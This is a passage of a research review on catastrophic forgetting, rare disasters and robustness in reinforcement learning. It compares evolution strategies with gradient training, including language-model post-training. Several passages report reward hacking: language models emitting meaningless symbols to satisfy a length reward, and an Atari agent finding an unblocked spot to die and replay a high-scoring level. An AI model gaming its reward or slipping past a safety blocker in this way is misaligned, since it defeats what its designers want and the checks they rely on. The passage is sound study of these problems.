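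Changing the search algorithm might also help. Ecoffet and André (2021), in *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, studied agents that had to choose a partner to cooperate with when few potential partners were willing. Gradient methods struggled because few episodes contained a useful signal. The rarity didn't affect an evolution strategy, which tries many randomly perturbed copies of a model and moves its parameters toward the better ones. The rare events were opportunities, though, and no algorithm can learn from a disaster that never occurs in training.

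### Why agents repeat disasters they had learned to avoid

An agent can also meet a disaster many times, learn to avoid it, and then do it again. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, a paper they first posted in 2016, studied this in deep Q-networks, or DQNs. A DQN is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts well from then on. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When a move leads from s to a new state s′ with reward r, training shifts Q(s, a) toward the target

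y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The agent keeps its recent moves in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

Early in training the agent makes many fatal mistakes. These are stored in the buffer, and the network learns low values for the actions that led to them. The agent then stops making those mistakes, so its new experience contains no deaths, and this gradually replaces the old experience in the buffer. Training continues to change the network's parameters, which all its estimates share, so the estimates for dangerous states drift even though the buffer no longer contains data about them. Eventually a fatal action has the highest estimated value again, and the agent takes it.

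A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the deaths. Keeping every experience and sampling them all equally doesn't help either, because the deaths become a smaller and smaller share of the total. An agent that stored its estimates in a table wouldn't have the problem, because changing one entry doesn't change the others, but a table is impractical when there are too many states to list. The ground-nesting birds in Haaland and Botero's model also returned during periods without floods, although they did so by outbreeding their neighbours.

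Lipton and colleagues designed a game called Adventure Seeker to show the effect simply. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise, and earns a reward equal to its position, so the reward is larger higher up the hill. If it moves past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move left when above a certain position and right when below it. A DQN quickly found a good policy, but with further training it came to always move right and fall off the edge.

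Their remedy was a second network, the fear model. Whenever the agent dies, the algorithm puts the last few states before the death into a permanent danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, and learns to output F(s), the probability that state s is a danger state. The DQN's target then becomes

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

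where λ, the fear factor, sets how strongly predicted danger counts. Dying is rare enough that the danger buffer never has to discard anything, and half of the fear model's training data concerns danger even if the agent hasn't died for a million steps.

In Adventure Seeker, with five states per death in the danger buffer and λ = 40, all the agents with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the other toy task, the agent has to balance a pole on a moving cart. With a short warning period, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear model predicted danger only in the last five moves, when the pole was already certain to fall. Lipton and colleagues extended the warning period to 20 moves. The successful agents' fear models often gave intermediate readings of 0.1 to 0.5, which left the agents time to correct their course.

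The results were less uniform on three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe. Agents with a fear model scored higher in all three. In Asteroids they also died less often, but in Seaquest they died about as often as ordinary DQNs. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the Seaquest agents may have traded lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, an ordinary DQN scored nothing in the few thousand episodes available. The fear model helped the agent learn to cross.

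Fear might also make an agent too timid. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most ε, a perfectly accurate fear model reduces the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04. The guarantee is useful only when a good policy can stay well away from danger, which is not possible in work such as surgery or racing.

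Showing the DQN its past catastrophes more often did not improve on the ordinary version. The fear model also marks the approach to a catastrophe as dangerous, and this seems to matter. But the method still requires someone to label each catastrophe after it happens, and the agent must be able to keep learning after its first few deaths.

### Switching learning off

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured the same problem in a different type of agent, one that adjusts its policy directly by gradient. They made the bottom of the screen in the game Pong off limits. For about four hours, a person watched the agent, blocked every attempt to enter the zone and penalized the agent for each one. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions, called the Blocker, then took over. Because the Blocker stopped every attempt, the researchers could count the catastrophes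 the agent would have caused without it.

| How the agent chose its actions | Attempts per episode, still learning | Attempts per episode, learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, according to the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The normal agent, in the top row, kept attempting about one catastrophe per hundred episodes long after it had mastered the game. The policy's probability of taking the catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalties without blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the most an agent could gain in an episode, but the catastrophe rate still didn't appear to approach zero.

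Gradient training had therefore found a policy that never attempted the catastrophe, at least when the agent always took the most probable action, but more training moved the agent away from that policy. A developer can prevent this drift by freezing the model before release. But the probability swung so widely that freezing this agent at the wrong moment would have made the fault permanent. To choose a good moment, the developer has to test for the catastrophe, and if it is rare, testing needs as many episodes as training would.

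The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner it cut deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version failed when the agent found a position at the very top of the screen where it could die without being blocked, which let it replay a high-scoring level.

This sort of supervision also takes longer when catastrophes are rare. The Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes in Pong. Roughly one in 166 of an untrained agent's decisions was catastrophic, so a person spending 0.8 seconds on each decision could collect the examples in about four hours. Once the agent had mostly learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate was one in 100,000, and Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting the same number would have taken 110 days.

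### Forgetting in recent systems

Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds the underlying forgetting. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient descent makes networks forget even when the source of the data never changes. Exact Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of every hypothesis with each observation, can adapt without forgetting but is rarely feasible for large networks. The study also found that networks learned most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting, so engineers can't just suppress all of it. Reinforcement learning is the extreme case because an agent's policy determines what it observes next.

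*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues, 2026) shows old experience leaving the buffer almost step by step. Simulated cars learned four types of parking in sequence, with 500,000 training steps for each. Agents using PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm that discards its data after each round, lost the first skill as soon as the second task began. Agents using SAC, which had a replay buffer of one million entries, kept the first skill until about step 1.25 million, when new data had overwritten half of the data from the first task. When the tasks alternated at random, the same agents learned them about as well as they had learned each task alone, so the networks had enough capacity to learn all four.

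The researchers in that experiment changed the tasks, but Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found that language models also forget when the set of training problems stays fixed. In the method they studied, the model answers each problem several times, and training reinforces answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none scores above the average and the problem has no effect on the update. Once a model has mastered a problem, training therefore stops reinforcing its correct answers, just as a DQN that avoids a cliff stops receiving data about it.

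To isolate the effect, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from such runs and trained fresh copies of each model to imitate them, either in the original order or shuffled. The copies that saw the original order forgot more in all six comparisons. They then replayed old successes during the reinforcement learning itself. For the largest model tested, with 8 billion parameters, the average drop from its best past performance on each maths problem shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 4.5, and its final score rose from 34.4% to 41.3%.

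Replaying old successes worked here, whereas replaying old catastrophes had not helped Lipton and colleagues' DQNs, possibly because a stored success shows the model exactly what to do, while a stored catastrophe shows only one thing to avoid. A model that completely forgets how to solve a problem also stops producing correct answers to learn from, and on one set of number puzzles learning stopped as a result. By contrast, an agent that forgets a danger will soon meet it again and relearn to avoid it, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road.

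Forgetting can also go unnoticed. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a coding agent that lost about ten points of reward between training steps 350 and 500 on tasks it no longer practised. The statistic used to track its progress covered only current tasks, so it couldn't show the loss. Part of the decline came from badly formatted output rather than lost knowledge.

These studies mostly measure lost skills, so they are only indirect evidence about catastrophes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) provides more direct evidence from language models that learned by reinforcement learning to handle harmful requests safely and were then trained further on ordinary instructions. Its proposed training objective, designed to make the safe behaviour withstand later changes to the model, preserved that behaviour better than the standard objective did. The problem Lipton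 and colleagues described therefore remains, although replay and more robust objectives now reduce it considerably.

### A delivery robot and the length of an episode

An agent with a perfect memory could still take a fatal risk if its objective favoured doing so. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot and it makes no more deliveries. A safe route takes 20 steps.

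A trip by the direct route is worth 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points on average, compared with 80 for the safe route. But a robot that always goes through the crowd will almost certainly be destroyed eventually. Baumann and colleagues use the example to introduce ergodicity. A reward process is ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average for one agent over an endless run. The direct route is not ergodic, because many robots on their first trip average 89 points, while a single robot averages zero over an endless run.

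But expected reward can handle this case if it is summed over all the robot's trips. Over n trips by the direct route, the expected total is 90 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ⁿ), which equals 8,910 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). The safe route earns 80n.

| Trips | Chance of surviving the direct route | Expected total, direct | Expected total, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 89 | 80 |
| 10 | 90% | 852 | 800 |
| 22 | 80% | 1,767 | 1,760 |
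| 23 | 79% | 1,839 | 1,840 |
| 100 | 37% | 5,649 | 8,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 8,910 | 80,000 |

Over 23 or more trips, the safe route has the higher undiscounted expected total. The fault lies in scoring each trip as a separate episode and starting the next one with an intact robot. Heavy discounting has the same effect. If each trip counts for γ times as much as the one before, the safe route scores higher only when γ is above about 0.92.

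The direct route gains 9.1 points per trip but carries a 1% risk of losing all future earnings, so it is worth taking only when those earnings are below 910 points. A robot that maximised its expected total would therefore take the safe route until its last 11 trips, then go through the crowd. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether 910 points covers the loss of a robot, which cannot be determined by making the episode longer.

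### A coin toss that ruins almost everyone

In Baumann and colleagues' other example, a longer horizon makes the problem worse. An agent starts with 100 points and chooses what fraction of its wealth to stake on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40%. If the agent stakes everything, its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% per round. Its wealth shrinks over time, as does the lineage that doubles in one year and falls to 0.4 of its size in the next.

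After two rounds the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Three of the four are losses, although the average is 110.25. After 1,000 rounds only about one player in 7,000 is ahead, but those few have won enough to keep the average rising.

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained an agent on this game with PPO and then ran the policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each. The median run ended with 0.00025 points. When they rewarded the change in the logarithm of wealth instead, the median was 5,645. But the first agent did better on its own objective, average wealth, which was about 48,000 over a million runs, compared with about 16,000 over the 100 runs of the agent trained on logarithms.

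A learner that maximises average reward per step instead of discounted reward would still stake everything, because its objective takes the expectation over possible outcomes before averaging over time.

But whether the expectation is misleading depends on whether the losses are independent and shared. If a company ran thousands of agents with independent coins and divided their money equally after every round, its wealth would grow by nearly 5% per round, and staking everything would be right. If all its agents depended on the same coin, sharing would not help. Haaland and Botero draw the same distinction between floods that reach some of the nests and floods that reach all of them. Likewise, for a fleet running one policy, expected reward is a reasonable guide when failures are independent but a poor one when the whole fleet fails together.

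### What the remedies need to know

For the coin game, the best objective is the long-run growth rate, which is the average change in the logarithm of wealth. It is highest at a stake of 25%, where a typical player gains about 0.6% per round. The logarithm is right here because wins and losses multiply, but somebody has to know that beforehand. Baumann and colleagues' earlier paper presents a way to learn a suitable transformation from data instead. The algorithm records a run of the game, measures how the size of the changes in wealth depends on current wealth, and rescales wealth so that the changes have a roughly constant spread. With this transformation, the median player ended with about 17,500 points.

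The 2026 paper describes two other approaches. One estimates the growth rate within a moving window along a single run and combines it with the usual objective, so a designer has to choose the window's length and how much weight to give each part. The other makes the agent face the same choice many times within one episode, so that losses accumulate during training. None of the three has gone beyond simple tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

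Logarithms also fail to distinguish between policies that could lose everything. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a policy with any chance of total loss gets the worst possible score, as it would under geometric mean fitness. Almost every real policy has such a chance, so to compare them a designer has to give ruin a finite value, which brings back the problem of deciding how heavily to penalize the disaster.

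A risk-averse objective can be a poor substitute. A common one applies an exponential function to the total reward so that bad outcomes count for more. Agents trained with it in the coin game learned to stake nothing, so they avoided ruin but never gained anything. This happened because the function didn't fit a game in which wealth multiplies.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result in the worst share α of cases. For the delivery robot's single trips, the worst 5% of direct trips are the 1% that end in destruction and another 4% that earn 90 points, for an average of 72. The safe route earns 80, so with α at 5% the robot would take it, even though each trip counts separately. If the designer sets α at 10% instead, the direct route averages 81 and the robot would go through the crowd.

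CVaR can multiply a disaster's weight by up to 1/α, but the disaster still has to appear in the sample, and with α = 1% only one episode in a hundred contributes to the estimate. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) addresses this shortage by fitting a curve to the losses above a high threshold and using it to estimate the tail. This is reasonable if the worst losses are larger versions of those in the sample, as a deep flood is of a shallow one, but the curve gives no information about losses with a different cause.

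Another option is to handle safety separately from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that safety is more than another reward term, since a violation may be rare but catastrophic, may be unacceptable even during training, and may not translate into a smooth penalty. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises expected reward while keeping a separate expected cost below a limit. The designer must specify the cost and the limit beforehand. The limit usually applies to the average cost, so it allows an occasional disaster if enough uneventful episodes offset it.

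Agents can also forget a constraint. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on a series of tasks near a coffee mug that it was not supposed to tip over. One agent was trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard method for learning under constraints. Although the rule about the mug never changed, the agent's violations rose sharply when the task switched from a tap to a button, and rose again when the button task returned.

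Coursey and colleagues tried to prevent this by subtracting the cost from the reward and penalising changes to parameters that had mattered in earlier tasks. They tested the method on a simulated running robot that had a speed limit and lost and regained its legs during training. It had the fewest violations of any method they tested and earned a slightly higher reward than constrained policy optimisation. The robot arm also kept to the rule about the mug when its task changed, but it completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for the agent that kept forgetting.

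## The same tasks trained by evolution strategies and by gradients

If selection can make a network reliable in a way that gradient training cannot, the difference should appear when both methods train the same network on the same task. Researchers have made this comparison with simulated robots, Atari games and language models, usually using an evolution strategy (ES) as the form of selection. Most of their robustness tests add random noise to the network's parameters, which resembles mutation. There is far less evidence on whether a network that tolerates such noise also copes better when its environment changes.

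### Three ways to update a network

Let f(θ) be the score of a network with parameters θ. An ES doesn't maximise f(θ) itself. It maximises the average score of a cloud of perturbed copies:

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

Here ε is a list of random numbers, one for each parameter, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E is the average over all such draws, and σ sets the width of the cloud.

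To improve J, the algorithm needs its gradient. Moving θ doesn't change the score at any given point z, only how likely the cloud is to contain that point. The cloud's density at z is proportional to exp(−|z − θ|²/2σ²), and the gradient of the logarithm of this density is (z − θ)/σ², which equals ε/σ. The gradient of the average score is therefore

∇J = (1/σ) · E[f(θ + σε) · ε]

With N copies, the update is

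θ ← θ + (α/Nσ) · Σ f(θ + σεᵢ) · εᵢ

where α is the step size. Programmers usually subtract the average score first, so that copies scoring above average pull θ toward them and those below average push it away.

A policy-gradient method varies the actions instead. The policy gives each action a a probability π(a|s) in state s, the agent samples its actions accordingly, and the update (in simplified form) is

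θ ← θ + η · Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Rₜ

where Rₜ is the reward from step t onward. Actions that led to high reward become more likely. The mathematics is nearly the same as for an ES, but an ES draws its random numbers once per copy, while a policy gradient draws new ones at every step.

A genetic algorithm (GA) creates each new member of the population as θ_parent + σε, without using a gradient formula. The parent is one of the best few percent of the previous generation, and the rest leave no descendants.

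The GA is therefore the closest of the three to selection by life and death. In an ES, a copy that fails badly can influence the next step as much as one that does very well. The ES objective, J, is also an ordinary average, so if 1% of the copies score zero and the rest are unaffected, J falls by only 1%.

### Why a wide cloud keeps away from edges

On a smooth landscape, J(θ) is approximately f(θ) plus σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives of f. These derivatives are negative at a peak and more negative at a sharper one, so an ES's objective is reduced more at sharp peaks than at broad ones. Suppose a network with one parameter can settle on a peak of height 10 where the score falls off as 50x², or on a peak of height 9 where it falls off as 5x². With σ = 0.1, the cloud's average score is 9.5 on the sharp peak and 8.95 on the broad one. With σ = 0.2, the averages are 8 and 8.8, so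 the broad peak now has the higher average.

*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed this preference on landscapes with only two parameters. The "donut" landscape is a smooth hill with the top cut out, so the score rises to the rim of the hole and then drops to zero. A gradient method that measures the slope at a single point climbs to the edge of the hole, and so does an ES with a very narrow cloud (σ = 0.002). An ES with a wider cloud (σ = 0.04) stops further back, where even the outer part of the cloud avoids the hole.

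With σ = 0.16, however, the cloud's centre moves into the middle of the hole. This gives the best average because most copies land in the high-scoring region around the hole. But engineers normally release the centre as the finished model, and here it would score zero. An ES thus moves the centre away from a danger when the danger lowers the average enough, but otherwise the centre may end up inside it.

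A wide cloud can also sample the ground beyond a drop. Lehman and colleagues tested two landscapes with a zero-score gap, one with high ground on the far side and one with nothing there. An ES with σ = 0.18 crossed the gap in the first and stayed put in the second. The gradient method could cross only with momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to each new one, and momentum also carried it over the edge when nothing lay beyond. But on a path that narrowed as it rose, the gradient method reached the top, while an ES with a wide cloud got stuck because too many of its copies fell off the sides.

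### A walking humanoid

Results from a landscape with two parameters may reveal little about a real network, so Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a simulated humanoid that had to walk quickly without wasting energy, controlled by a network with about 167,000 parameters. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) had shown that the ES they used could compete with gradient methods, though it sometimes needed up to ten times as much data. The gradient method was TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

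The third method was a GA with a population of 12,501, of which only the top 5% survived each generation. Its mutations had σ = 0.00224, about a ninth of the ES's 0.02, because larger mutations broke too many offspring for evolution to make progress.

Lehman and colleagues took ten models from each method, all scoring about 6,000, the usual standard for a competent gait. They made 1,000 noisy versions of each model and tested each version 100 times. A model's robustness score was the median score of its noisy versions divided by its own score without noise.

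The ES models were clearly the most robust, partly because the test used exactly the parameter noise that ES had trained with, whereas TRPO had trained without any. Lehman and colleagues point out that a low score on this test would not make TRPO a deficient method.

The GA's result is more surprising. The GA was the method most like natural selection, and it had also trained with parameter noise and eliminated 95% of its population a thousand times, yet it produced the least robust networks in this experiment. They were less robust than TRPO's even when the GA's networks received only the small mutations they had evolved with and TRPO's received larger noise. Too little training does not explain this, because the GA used about 62.5 million episodes, compared with one million for the ES, and TRPO needed less simulation than either.

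### Survival of the flattest

Natural selection can favour robustness to mutation if the mutation rate is high enough. Wilke and colleagues (2001) studied this in digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They called the outcome at high mutation rates "survival of the flattest", because the winners were on broad, flat peaks of the fitness landscape.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose one program makes 12 copies of itself per generation and stops working if a mutation hits any of 100 vital instructions. A slower program makes 9 copies but has only 50 vital instructions. The table shows how many working copies each produces on average:

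| Chance of mutation per instruction | Fast, fragile program | Slow, robust program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 4.4 | 5.4 |

The fast program wins at the low mutation rate but loses to the slow one at the high rate. Broken copies leave no descendants at either rate, so the death of failures is not enough to produce robustness. Mutations must also be frequent enough that fragile lineages lose more from broken copies than they gain from speed.

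This could explain the GA's poor results, because fragility barely reduced a lineage's success when mutations were small. Lehman and colleagues add that the pressure toward robustness also depends on the algorithm not copying its best members unchanged into the next generation, since fragility does not harm a member that never mutates. They suggest that a modified GA might match the ES, but they did not test one.

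### Atari games give a different ranking

Later in 2018, a team that again included Lehman found no such advantage for ES. For *An Atari Model Zoo*, the team (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) trained or obtained several networks for each of seven algorithms and tested them on a subset of 13 games. Two of the algorithms were policy-gradient methods (A2C and IMPALA), three were value-based methods related to the DQNs in Lipton and colleagues' experiments, and the other two were the ES and the GA.

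The researchers expected the two evolutionary methods to tolerate parameter noise best, since both had trained with it. They found no clear trend across the games, but the two policy-gradient methods were somewhat more robust than the rest, relative to the scores they started from.

Several differences may explain why the Atari and humanoid results conflict. On Atari, the researchers added noise only to the layers that process the image, because the later layers differed between algorithms. They also didn't match the networks by score. The humanoid experiment was a cleaner comparison, but it covered only one task and one gradient method. The Atari result does mean that training with parameter noise doesn't reliably make a network the most robust to it.

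Such and colleagues also added noise to the images that the agents saw, a test closer to a change in the surroundings. The four methods that learn a policy directly, two evolutionary and two policy-gradient, lost a smaller share of their scores than the value-based methods did. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the value-based methods had higher scores to lose. Still, it suggests that robustness to this noise may depend more on what the network learns to output than on whether selection or a gradient trained it.

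In the game Seaquest, A2C, the ES and the GA all tended to converge on the same mediocre way of playing.

### From noisy parameters to a changed environment

Parameter noise changes an agent's actions and a slippery floor changes their effects, so a network that tolerates one might tolerate the other. Lehman and colleagues raised this possibility but left it for future work. The early evidence was discouraging, since *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) trained Atari agents with ES and found that on some games even the best ones were not robust to noise in the environment.

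The best evidence for a link comes from gradient training. In 2021 Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also perform well. If L is the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, SAM solves

min over θ of [ max over |ε| ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ]

In each update, SAM computes the gradient at θ, moves the parameters a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses this second gradient to update the original θ. This requires only one extra gradient computation per update. SAM is more pessimistic than an ES because it optimizes for the worst point within a small distance of θ, while an ES optimizes the average over its cloud.

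In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) combined SAM with PPO. In their first example, a simulated agent has to get past two obstacles with a narrow gap between them. The agent trained with ordinary PPO took the shortest path, close to the obstacles, where a slight error in its movements could cause a collision. The agent trained with SAM took a wider route.

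They also offer a proof. If changing the parameters by up to a distance E leaves the reward unchanged, the policy tolerates errors in its actions of a size Δ, where

Δ ≤ ‖J‖ · E + a term of order E²

and J here is the matrix of how strongly each action responds to each parameter. As written, this is an upper limit on the tolerated error and does not guarantee any minimum. For changes in the environment itself, Lee and Yoon give only an informal argument. The experiments are therefore the stronger evidence.

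In those experiments, all the policies trained by PPO alone or with SAM learned in an unmodified simulator. Lee and Yoon then added noise to the actions, changed the weight of the robot's torso or changed the friction of the ground. These are the average rewards for a two-legged walker, with the unmodified result first in each cell:

| Change after training | PPO | PPO with SAM | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
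| Noisy actions | 4,883 → 607 | 5,129 → 2,033 | 4,020 → 764 |
| Torso 20% heavier | 4,957 → 782 | 5,205 → 5,284 | 4,393 → 4,343 |
| Friction 12% lower | 4,996 → 4,756 | 5,073 → 5,134 | 4,426 → 2,828 |

RARL is a gradient method that trains the agent against a learned adversary. In the most striking comparison, PPO scored about the same with and without SAM before the torso was made heavier, but only the version with SAM could still walk well afterward. SAM also helped the other two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a running "cheetah", but with very high friction it did slightly worse than some alternatives.

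Flatness in the parameters can protect against moderate changes in the body and the ground. In 2018 Lehman and colleagues wrote that this property was "not easily available" to gradient methods that work from a single point, but gradient training can now produce it. Lee and Yoon did not include an ES, so their results don't show whether an ES would give the same protection or whether SAM would give more.

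ES has its own weakness when training conditions vary, because it evaluates each copy by its score, and a copy that happened to get easy conditions looks better than it is. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) illustrates this with a simple volleyball game, in which PPO handled more variation than the ES did. The ES could handle the same range of conditions once the researchers reduced the luck in its evaluations. This matters for robustness because varying the training conditions is one of the main ways to prepare an agent for surprises.

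### Evolution strategies for language models

For several years researchers assumed that ES couldn't train networks with billions of parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that it could, with only 30 perturbed copies per step, where earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Their main comparison was with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that, like the one Shen and colleagues studied, compares a group of answers to the same question. It makes each answer more or less likely according to

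A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

where r is the answer's own reward. The ES standardised the scores of its perturbed copies in the same way.

On Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target, the ES raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 31.2% to 66.8%. The better of two GRPO versions reached 54.2%. The ES also did better on all six other models.

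A second task bears more closely on robustness. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving answers about as long as the shortest correct answer, without checking whether they were right. A model can exploit this reward by producing a few meaningless symbols. Models trained with GRPO sometimes did this when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, but larger penalties prevented it. Models trained with ES never did it in the reported runs, even without a penalty. Their reward also varied less over four runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

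Qiu and colleagues explain this by the cloud of copies around each parameter setting. They argue that a trick that earns a high reward usually works only for precise settings, so most of the copies around it would score badly. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* doubts this, since a reward function does not distinguish tricks from honest solutions and there is no obvious reason why tricks should be more fragile. The objection seems right in general. For example, a model that always prints the same symbol could well keep doing so after a lot of noise is added to its parameters. Testing the explanation would require adding such noise to models that have learned tricks of this kind.

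Even if flatness is the reason, gradient methods can pursue it too. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does so for language models. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that flattening the reward with respect to both inputs and parameters worked best against reward hacking in image generators. The two traditions have also begun to merge. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) adds SAM to GRPO, and *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes ES-SAM, which adds a similar search to an ES.

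### Progress when every copy is worse

In November 2026, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, including several of Qiu's co-authors, reported a result in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that makes the flatness explanation harder to defend. They tracked how many perturbed copies scored higher than their parent model. Early in training, many did. Partway through, the number fell to around zero and stayed there, while the parent kept improving. This happened with two language models and a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits.

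Because there are billions of parameters, random perturbations all have nearly the same length and do about the same amount of damage. The small differences between the copies' scores reflect which perturbations point partly uphill. When the ES averages 30 of them, the uphill part keeps its size, while the random sideways part shrinks by a factor of √30, or about 5.5. The resulting step therefore improves the model, even though no single copy was better than the original.

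An algorithm that replaced the parent only when a copy beat it would have stopped improving at that point. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving a short distance toward the best of the 30 copies, which worked, but not as well as averaging. Progress was also slower when the cloud was narrow enough to contain copies better than the parent. So an ES of this kind can estimate a useful direction from copies that are all worse than the parent, whereas natural selection depends on finding and keeping superior variants.

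The noise also did more harm as training continued. On small Sudoku puzzles, it hardly changed the original model's average score. After 500 steps of ES, noise of the same size pushed scores several standard deviations below the parent's. The original model had less skill to lose, and the experiment didn't measure how a GRPO model would respond. Still, we would not expect the harm to grow if ES simply led a language model to ever flatter regions.

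### What the models forget

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Under ES, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. Under GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. They also found a smaller benefit from ES than Qiu and colleagues had. GRPO was slightly ahead on most tasks, and with one small Llama model it beat ES on Countdown by 37.6% to 15.2%.

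After 500 steps, ES had moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large changes, which affected nearly all the parameters.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on four tasks in sequence, using either evolution strategies (ES) or GRPO, a gradient method. The two methods reached similar accuracy on each task, but ES moved the parameters 87 to 107 times as far. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the ES model dropped from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. ES tended to lose more accuracy on tasks learned earlier in the sequence. In a repeat with a Llama model, accuracy on Countdown fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under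 ES after the three later tasks, but rose slightly under GRPO.

Hoy and colleagues explain the long distance as a random walk. Most directions in such a large network have almost no effect on the reward, so nothing holds the parameters in place along them, and the leftover noise from each ES step accumulates. In a completely flat landscape, the expected squared distance is

D² = α² · T · d / N

where T is the number of steps and d the number of parameters. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d of about 4 billion and N = 30), 100 steps give D ≈ 87 and 400 steps give D ≈ 173. The measured distances were 87.28 after the first task and 173.00 after the fourth.

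Nearly all the movement is therefore unrelated to what the model has learned. When Hoy and colleagues blended the ES and GRPO models in various proportions, the mixtures worked about as well as the originals, so the two methods had not found separate kinds of solution. The drift resembles what can happen to a trait that selection no longer maintains. Mutations affecting the trait accumulate, whether or not they damage it, because they don't kill the organisms that carry them. GRPO adds much less random movement, so the model keeps most of its old abilities.

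Large parameter changes need not cause forgetting, however. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that ES moved the parameters of four models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but largely preserved performance on tasks outside the training set. Undoing most of the smaller changes hardly affected the trained skill. The researchers suggest that Abdi and colleagues' model had overfitted its 200 training examples. This may partly explain the different results, but Hoy and colleagues, who also used 200 examples per task, saw no overfitting when they trained on each task alone.

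Ba and colleagues' results also depend on how many tries a model gets. The table averages their scores on five tasks that the models had not trained on, after fine-tuning on grade-school mathematics:

| Model | Measure | Before | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Right on a single try | 35.1% | 35.9% | 35.2% |
| | Right at least once in 32 | 77.0% | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| Llama, 3 billion | Right on a single try | 37.3% | 39.6% | 38.8% |
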